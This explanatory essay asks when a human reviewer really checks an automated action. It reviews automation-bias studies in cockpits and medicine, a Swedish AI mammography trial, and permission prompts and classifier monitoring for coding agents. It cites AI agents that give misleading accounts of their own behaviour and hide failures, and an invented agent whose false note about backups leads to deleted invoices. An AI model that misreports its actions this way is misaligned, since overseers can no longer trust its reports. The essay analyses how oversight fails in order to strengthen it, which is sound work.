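# When a human in the loop is a real check on an action, and when the person only carries it out

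## Performing an action and being able to stop it

A "human in the loop" is a person who has to act or give approval before some step in an automated process takes effect. Companies, armies and legislators often point to such a person when asked what keeps an automated system from doing harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses can become training material. All three give a person a place in the process, but that person may not be able to stop a mistake, as an invented example shows.

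Suppose a company will owe its storage provider another year's fee if it hasn't left by six in the evening. Ruth, an engineer, has asked an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out the steps of a task) to delete whatever the company no longer needs. At eight minutes to six, the agent gives her a deletion command, with a note saying that everything it deletes has a copy elsewhere. The note is wrong, because one folder holds the only copy of three years of invoices. Ruth's manager has already asked twice whether the job is done. Ruth reads the note, pastes the command and presses Enter, and the invoices are lost.

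In another version of the case, the command goes to her colleague Owen at two in the afternoon. It comes with a list, produced by the storage system and not by the agent, of every folder the command would delete and the date of each folder's last backup. Owen has looked after that system for years. He has the whole afternoon to decide, the command cannot run without his approval, and the company would rather pay the fee than have him guess. He refuses because the list shows no backup date for the invoices.

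In both versions, the company could truthfully write that a human had the final decision. Ruth's keystroke didn't protect the files, because they would have been lost at about the same time if the agent had been able to run the command itself. But Owen's answer depended on whether the command was harmful.

### Performers and overseers

Ruth is a *performer*, the person whose own act, such as pressing a button, signing a form or sending a payment, carries out the step. Owen is an *overseer*, someone placed to judge the step before it takes effect and able to stop it. Only the overseer is what risk managers call a *control*, a measure meant to prevent or catch a harmful event. The difference matters most for an *irreversible action*, one whose effects nobody can undo, or only with great difficulty or expense, because no later correction makes up for a bad approval.

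The more familiar loop terms describe a person's position in the process, not what the person knows or is allowed to do. With a human *in* the loop, a step does not take effect until a person acts or approves, which is true of both Ruth and Owen. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This works only if some signal lets the person distinguish a bad action from a merely unusual one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance but sees harm to any one individual late.

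People who run hazardous plants drew a similar line long before there were AI agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for its nuclear and other facilities, refers to a "performer or verifier". The verifier checks that an operation, or the position of a component, meets set criteria, and must be independent, so that watching or taking part in the operation doesn't influence the check. Someone who watches a colleague read the procedure, look at the label and turn the valve will naturally assume that it was the right valve. The verifier should therefore usually come later, alone, and read the label afresh. Where a wrong move could shut down critical equipment or set off a safety system, a later check would be too late, so the two people identify the component separately and agree on the action before the operator touches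 anything.

One person can both work with an AI system and oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people do the work with the system, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. The paper states that these are roles, not individuals. A radiologist may use a diagnostic program to read a scan and also catch and override its errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that anyone who uses an AI agent and approves its steps also has both roles.

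Someone who must both perform an action and be able to stop it can have conflicting aims. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also guard against unfair rankings by the software. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Ruth, likewise, wanted the job finished by six, which is a poor frame of mind for seeking reasons to stop.

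A person's job title is therefore a poor guide to whether they oversee an action or only perform it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each would get. Client advisors were the official human supervisors and could override the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged overrides or prohibited them. An advisor whose office prohibited overrides was officially an overseer but could only carry out the algorithm's decision. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this "quasi-automation",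 in which a person serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process. A person's role can also change within a day. If Ruth had Owen's list, his afternoon and his freedom to refuse, she would be an overseer.

### What a check needs

Owen's situation differed from Ruth's in six ways. One was that he had information that did not come only from the system he was checking. Ruth had a note from the same agent that had written the command, so if the agent had misread the files, the note and the command would contain the same error and agree with each other. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can also give misleading accounts of their own behaviour or produce reports that conceal failures, and argue that a human in the loop is a real solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

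A person needs enough time and competence to use the information. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That seems too little time to also weigh a computer's risk assessment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), discussing military uses of AI, calls for both knowledge of the subject and training in the pitfalls of the overseer's role. The main pitfall is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or rely on the absence of one, instead of checking. Even an expert is not a useful safeguard if they treat the AI's suggestion as beyond challenge.

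A real check also requires the authority to stop the action. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, but the external advisory group it had set up had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does nothing or a refusal in a workplace where nobody takes refusals into account. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, can still be a real one. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make a related distinction between the person or institution that delegates authority to an AI system and the operator who approves its actions on that principal's behalf. They warn against treating the mere presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control. An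 operator may have the button but lack the standing to use it against the wishes of whoever set the deadline.

The authority to stop an action is a weak check if using it has bad consequences for the person who holds it. The EDPS observes that operators may leave a system's output unchanged because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. Even paperwork can discourage overrides. An overseer who must file a report after every override, but not after an approval, has a reason to approve. Sterz and colleagues raise this possibility, though they also expect that having to explain a decision can make people more attentive. Requiring reasons for both approvals and overrides would presumably keep more of that benefit.

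Last, the check has to come before the action becomes irreversible. Reviewing a sample of past decisions may well improve the system, but it cannot bring back the invoices. It is also easy to misjudge when an action becomes irreversible. If the agent had already overwritten the invoices at noon, in an earlier step that nobody reviewed, Owen's careful review that afternoon would have come too late to save them.

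Sterz and colleagues ask when a person can reliably reduce a risk, and they give a shorter list of four conditions. The practical conditions support these four roughly as follows.

| Condition | What it means | What helps to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Authority to stop; a place before the point of no return |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and about what would reduce it | Independent information; time; competence |
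| Self-control | The person can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through | Competence; freedom from threats |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Freedom from penalty for stopping |

The match is inexact in places. Competence is deliberately left out of the four conditions because it means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. It still belongs in a practical list because an employer can test for it before giving someone the job. Penalties can affect two of the conditions. A penalty that amounts to an outright threat undermines self-control, according to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), because somebody else is then steering the overseer's actions. Milder pressure affects the overseer's intentions. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, Australia's automated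 scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It finds that staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but that management wanted a high volume of debt notices and many employees processed them without proper review.

Tedium can also undermine self-control, a problem that a list of working conditions tends to miss. If watching over a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, the oversight fails, even if that person has perfect information and a working stop button.

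Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A performer can therefore sign for an action and take the blame for it without being morally responsible in this sense. Wagner goes further and treats heavy legal liability on the operator as a warning sign, because the person may be there mainly to absorb the liability when the system fails. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this account, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These perceptions don't prove how responsible the participants actually were.

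### Counting what gets through

Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of it is enough. Some simple arithmetic at least makes the degrees visible. Let *H* be the number of harmful actions that reach a person. The person notices a share *d* of them, and stops a share *s* of those noticed. The number that get through is then

H × (1 − d × s).

If a person reviews ten harmful actions, notices half of them (d = 0.5) and stops four in five of those they notice (s = 0.8), they stop four and six get through. The *catch rate*, d × s, is the share of harmful actions put before a person that the person stops. Here it is 0.4, though someone told only that the reviewer acts on 80 per cent of the problems she sees may expect it to be higher.

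Lack of information or competence lowers *d*, and lack of authority or fear of a penalty lowers *s*. The two shares correspond fairly closely to what Gaube and colleagues call monitoring and intervention. In their account, monitoring requires that the relevant signs be available and that the person detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. Too little time can lower both shares. A person may not be able to understand a warning in a few seconds, and even someone who has understood it may not reach the button if the chance to override lasts only a split second.

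Because the shares multiply, the catch rate can never be higher than the smaller of them.

| The person's situation, with ten harmful actions | d | s | Number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Full authority, same information | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Better information, same authority | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.8 on average |
| Sees everything, may stop nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 10 |

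Giving this reviewer an absolute veto, and changing nothing else, prevents one more harmful action in ten. Better information prevents about three more. In an office where reviewers let harmful actions through because they feared the boss, the veto would prevent more of them than better information would.

The formula leaves out harmful actions that never reach the person, and it counts a deleted test file the same as a deleted archive. It also leaves out harmless actions that the person stops by mistake, so someone who refuses every request has a perfect catch rate but is useless. A person's *d* is not fixed, and it can fall as requests pile up and attention to them declines, an effect known as approval fatigue.

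The catch rate is also easy to confuse with the share of requests a reviewer approves, which organisations can collect much more easily. Suppose 1,000 requests include ten harmful ones. A perfect overseer approves 990 of them, the reviewer with a catch rate of 0.4 approves 996, and a reviewer who rubber-stamps every request approves all 1,000. Their approval rates would look nearly the same on a monthly report. Wagner suggests that an operator who only very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency. That is a reasonable test where the machine is often wrong, but even a good overseer will rarely disagree with a machine that is nearly always right. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS reads this figure with caution, since it may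 reflect trust in the tool as well as a lack of independent judgment. To work out a catch rate, someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong.

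## Experiments on people who check automated advice

Experimenters decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, so they can calculate the share of those errors that people catch. Psychologists have run these experiments since the early 1990s, at first with students and pilots in flight simulators and more recently with doctors who consult language models.

### Errors in simulated cockpits

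Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for system malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those whose routine varied.

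Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed the automated system's failures when they also had an aircraft to fly. The researchers called this "complacency", which suggests a fault of character. But people who only had to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable it was, so the participants were able to recognise a failure.

In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have seen. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times over eight trials. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to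 press. It failed to announce six events, and six other times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. In the terms of the previous section, the catch rate was about 59 per cent with the aid and 97 per cent without it. Psychologists call these misses *errors of omission*, meaning that a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not report it. Skitka counted any button press, even the wrong one, as noticing an event, so the students probably did not notice the events they missed.

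The six wrong instructions produced *errors of commission*, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice. The students followed 3.92 of the six on average, and 23 per cent followed all six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen each time.

The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A company that compared only those totals would reasonably buy the aid, without learning that its staff had become much worse at spotting the events the aid missed.

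Airline pilots, unlike the students in simulated-flight experiments, have trained for years to cross-check instruments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulated high-technology cockpit (*Automation Bias*, 1998). The pilots missed rather more than half of the automation failures that the experimenters had planted. They also shut down an engine after a false message announced a fire that the other instruments did not confirm. When they later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Overseers who are asked what they checked before a bad approval may therefore give a sincere but wrong answer.

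### Attention and trust

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. These estimates don't fit well with the idea that the students simply trusted the aid too much. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and markers made more errors of both kinds, but this correlation can't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

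Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and explained why people fail to check automation mainly by how they divide their limited attention among tasks. If a machine handles one of a person's tasks, checking it takes attention away from the others and usually finds nothing wrong, so the person checks a little less. Usually nothing bad follows, which makes checking less seem sensible, and the person cuts back further. The competing tasks draw attention away from the machine, and the person's trust in it affects how quickly this happens. When the machine does fail, the person may not be looking, or may look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows.

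On this account, omission and commission errors have much in common, but a later experiment found some differences in their causes. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) traced omissions to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors partly to a failure to take in the contrary information and partly to a belief that the machine's judgment was better. Failing to take in the information lowers *d*, the share of harmful actions a person notices. Believing that the machine's judgment is better lowers *s*, the share of noticed problems that the person stops, because someone who sees the conflict but defers to the machine has noticed the problem without stopping it.

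Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, in novices or experts. Someone with four tasks and enough attention for three will neglect one of them even after a stern reminder, though a reminder might work if the problem were carelessness.

### Rare errors, experience and accountability

Real systems are usually wrong less often than experimental ones, and rare errors are harder to catch. People who seldom find what they are looking for become quicker to conclude that it isn't there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

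*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a similar pattern among radiologists. The researchers assembled 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had caught 61 per cent of these cancers and correctly cleared 98 per cent of the healthy women. Radiologists in the study, who read the set without AI, caught 81 per cent of the cancers but cleared only 67 per cent of the healthy women. The study also differed from ordinary screening in other ways, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

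In the same study, the radiologists then used AI support that its makers had calibrated to ordinary screening. They now correctly cleared 86 per cent of the healthy women but caught only 75 per cent of the cancers. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without AI, but missed 39 that they had found without it. The advice seems to have made them more reluctant to flag cancer, as they would be in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. A single accuracy figure would hide that the advice made them better at clearing healthy women and worse at finding cancer.

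These results bear on nearly all the experiments in this section. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, and some of the medical studies deliberately include an error in half the cases. If people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, those studies probably overstate how well someone would catch errors from a system that fails once in a thousand times.

Experience helps people check automated advice, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had written the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to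 build trust in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well on cases the software got right (middle column). A hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would learn nothing about which of them could catch the software's mistakes. Even the very experienced readers misread more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

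In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment, radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84 per cent of assessments when a language model's estimate of the cancer risk was right, and in 67 per cent when the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Accuracy dropped significantly among residents early in their training but held steady among advanced ones. It is unclear why advanced residents resisted the wrong advice when very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment did not. The advice took a different form, and its errors may have been easier to spot.

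Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, participants made fewer errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some airline pilots, they found no significant effect on performance. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

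Perhaps airline pilots already take responsibility for what they do, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. But the researchers looked for the link between felt accountability and checking only after the experiment, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Neither result gives an employer much reason to think that requiring a signature will make a hurried reviewer careful.

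### Adding a second checker

When one person misses problems, the natural remedy is to add a second. If each person misses 30 per cent of problems, and their misses are independent, only 9 per cent of problems will get past both (0.3 × 0.3).

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs on a shorter version of the flight task. Again the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 per cent, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31 per cent of the events, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would probably have shown up in a study of this size.

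Skitka had reason to expect that having several people watch might help less than hoped. People tend to put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. She cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a computer screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Each person who knows that a colleague is also watching has a reason to look a little less hard.

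However, the design gave the second student little chance to help. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through, saw the same screen as the pilot and had the same automated aid, and only the pilot could press the buttons. This setup models a busy office fairly well, but it falls well short of the independent verification that the U.S. Department of Energy asks for. NASA researchers ran a parallel simulation with crews of professional pilots and found that automation bias persisted, although the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

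The same experiment tested some simpler remedies. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid nor telling participants that they *must* verify the instructions had a significant effect. Teaching them about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 of six. This improvement is somewhat at odds with the later verdict that training cannot prevent automation bias. But the trained participants still followed more than four in ten wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as the other participants.

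A second check can work when it is separate from the first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so they could not rely on it. If the AI's risk score was above a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. However, the extra checker was a machine, which doesn't reduce its effort because others are also checking, so the result doesn't prove that an extra person would have done as well.

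### Doctors and language models

People may find a language model's fluent argument for its answer harder to resist than a number on a cockpit gauge. Medical experiments have begun to measure how well doctors check such answers.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. The researchers offered half the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six. About 70 per cent of participants looked at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's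 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three assessors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent and those with flawed ones 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. These averages cover all six cases, including the three with no planted error. If the errors did not affect scores on those three, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

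Some of that loss comes from lacking good advice rather than from automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on the same three cases, so a doctor who spotted a planted error and ignored it would still have been at a disadvantage. Separating the two effects would have required a third group with no advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not protect doctors from the combined effect. In a 2026 follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warning cues about the likely accuracy of each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

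*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In each consultation, a computer decided at random whether the doctor would see diagnostic suggestions from an AI assistant. The assistant produced suggestions even when they were hidden, so the researchers could count, for comparison, how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without having seen it.

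In consultations where the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 38.8 per cent of the time when the suggestion was hidden and 55.8 per cent when it was visible. Some agreement occurs even without the AI's influence because difficult cases mislead both doctors and software. The 17-point gap is about what one would expect from automation bias, but with so few doctors and consultations it could also be chance (P = 0.09). Overall, doctors did better with the assistant, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. However, at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, as they could in a real surgery.

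In a third design, doctors answer before they see the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. This design comes closest to measuring a catch rate directly, though it was not a randomised trial, since everyone went through the same steps.

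Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 65 per cent. Chanda and colleagues regard this as discriminating use of advice rather than blind deference. But the rate depended heavily on how physicians judged the citations. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

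The numbers are small, and the experimenters did not control how physicians perceived the citations. A confusing question might both make a wrong answer look well supported and leave the physician less sure of the right one. The pattern is still worrying, because citations are supposed to give readers an independent way to check an answer, and here the system being checked chose which sources to show, much as Ruth's agent wrote its own reassuring note about backups. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

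Most overseers also work under less favourable conditions than these physicians, who wrote down their own answers first and could then compare them with the machine's. Most overseers see the recommendation first, so they have to form an independent opinion while already knowing what the machine recommended.

### When people ignore good advice

People can also rely on automated advice too little. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the EU's AI Act names no psychological bias except automation bias, although overseers are likely to be subject to several. One of these is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who named the effect in 2015, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on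 its forecasts, even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster.

Doctors have left good advice unused too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and conventional references or the references alone. The median scores were 76 and 74 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only the references. The physicians who had GPT-4 would have done better if they had deferred to it more. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, doctors did improve with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

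The same people can both accept bad advice and reject good advice. In the dermatology study, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted the model's correct one only 64 per cent of the time, so they rejected good advice about as often as they gave in to bad advice. Making them more sceptical would probably have preserved some right answers but also led them to reject more valid corrections. Which mistake matters more depends on its consequences. If a mistaken approval is irreversible and a mistaken refusal wastes an afternoon, it makes sense to accept quite a few needless refusals.

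There is also evidence that doctors don't simply copy a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics of a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't, and the two sets of notes didn't differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. The trial is weaker evidence that doctors catch the chatbot's errors, because the researchers didn't plant any, and a doctor who accepted one bad assessment in fifty would barely change the averages.

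### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the ordinary kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms by risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score, and that the software also supported the radiologists as they read.

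Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI.

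The trial does not prove that radiologists reliably catch the software's errors, because it compared two complete arrangements by the number of cancers each one found. That number includes cancers that the AI flagged and the radiologist confirmed, as well as cancers that the AI rated low and the radiologist spotted anyway, and only the second group are catches in the sense used here.

The published detection rate for screening with AI is 80.5 per cent, but a hospital cannot tell from it how often radiologists find cancers that the software misses. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with cancer, screening would find 805. Suppose the software flagged 780 of the cancers and the radiologists confirmed them all. The radiologists would then have found 25 of the 220 it missed, or 11 per cent. If the software flagged only 700 and they again confirmed them all, they would have found 105 of the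 300 it missed, or 35 per cent.

The division of work fits well with what the experiments found about attention. Two radiologists read the mammograms most likely to show cancer, where a careful search more often finds it, and time is saved on those where a second reading would seldom find anything. Radiologists look hardest at the mammograms the software selects, which is easier than staying equally alert to every one.

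Human review matters most for a woman whose cancer the software has scored as low risk. Her mammogram goes to a single radiologist, among many from healthy women, with the low score attached. These conditions are close to those in which Wolfe's volunteers and Skitka's students missed the most. The finding on cancers between screenings suggests that the arrangement as a whole misses no more of them than two radiologists would. It does not show how often the single radiologist overrules a wrong low score. Measuring that would require a count of the cancers that the software scored low and the radiologist found.

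## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. Their users are in much the same position as the radiologist who reads the low-risk mammograms, since nearly every request is harmless and the rare bad one may look like the rest. The maker of one such agent, Claude Code, has published how often a person caught something that the automated check would have let through, a count that the mammography trial lacks.

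The use of coding agents has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31 per cent of developers reported using them in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59 per cent did.

### What the user sees

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally asked the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users who tired of answering could click "don't ask again" for some commands or turn off the requests altogether.

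How much a user can learn from an approval request depends on the proposed action. For a file edit, the user may get a *diff*, which shows the lines the agent would add and remove. For a plan, the user gets an outline in ordinary language. But most requests in commercial products are for single commands, and according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), these show the least, typically the raw command on one line.

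A command can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, some of them among those 80, the request contained too little information for the user.

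The user also has to judge whether a command fits the task, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out. Deleting a folder may be necessary for one task but do serious damage in another. The request may also lack information the user needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about steps that look acceptable one at a time. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a shared folder, and an hour later ask to make the folder public. A user who has forgotten the first request could easily approve the second.

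The person answering these requests is also the person who wants the work finished. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 80 per cent said they did so to complete tasks faster. Reading each request carefully uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and nobody else is there to do it. When these developers interrupted an agent, about two-thirds did so because it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only a third because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This doesn't prove that they neglected danger, as agents presumably misunderstand tasks much more often than they attempt destructive commands.

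In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a manager can infer little about how an engineer answers permission requests from how thoroughly she checks code. The two checks protect against different things, because a command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

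Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The developers were reporting their own habits, and the sample does not represent developers in general, but it isn't obvious why anyone would exaggerate how often they skip close review.

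Developers who inspected diffs were less likely than other developers to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people are more likely to read diffs.

### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most of its individual and small-team customers to approve each step. New sessions started in *auto mode*, in which a separate AI model, the classifier, judges the agent's commands in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

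The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without the classifier's approval, but most other commands go through two stages of review. The first is a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking and outputs only a yes or no. If it flags a command, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and often allows the command. At both stages, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

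This classifier would never have received the note that reassured Ruth. It wouldn't have received Owen's list either, because Anthropic also withheld the results from the agent's tools, partly to keep out hostile instructions hidden in web pages or files. The company has since started giving it a few facts of that kind, such as the current state of the project before a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes.

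To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

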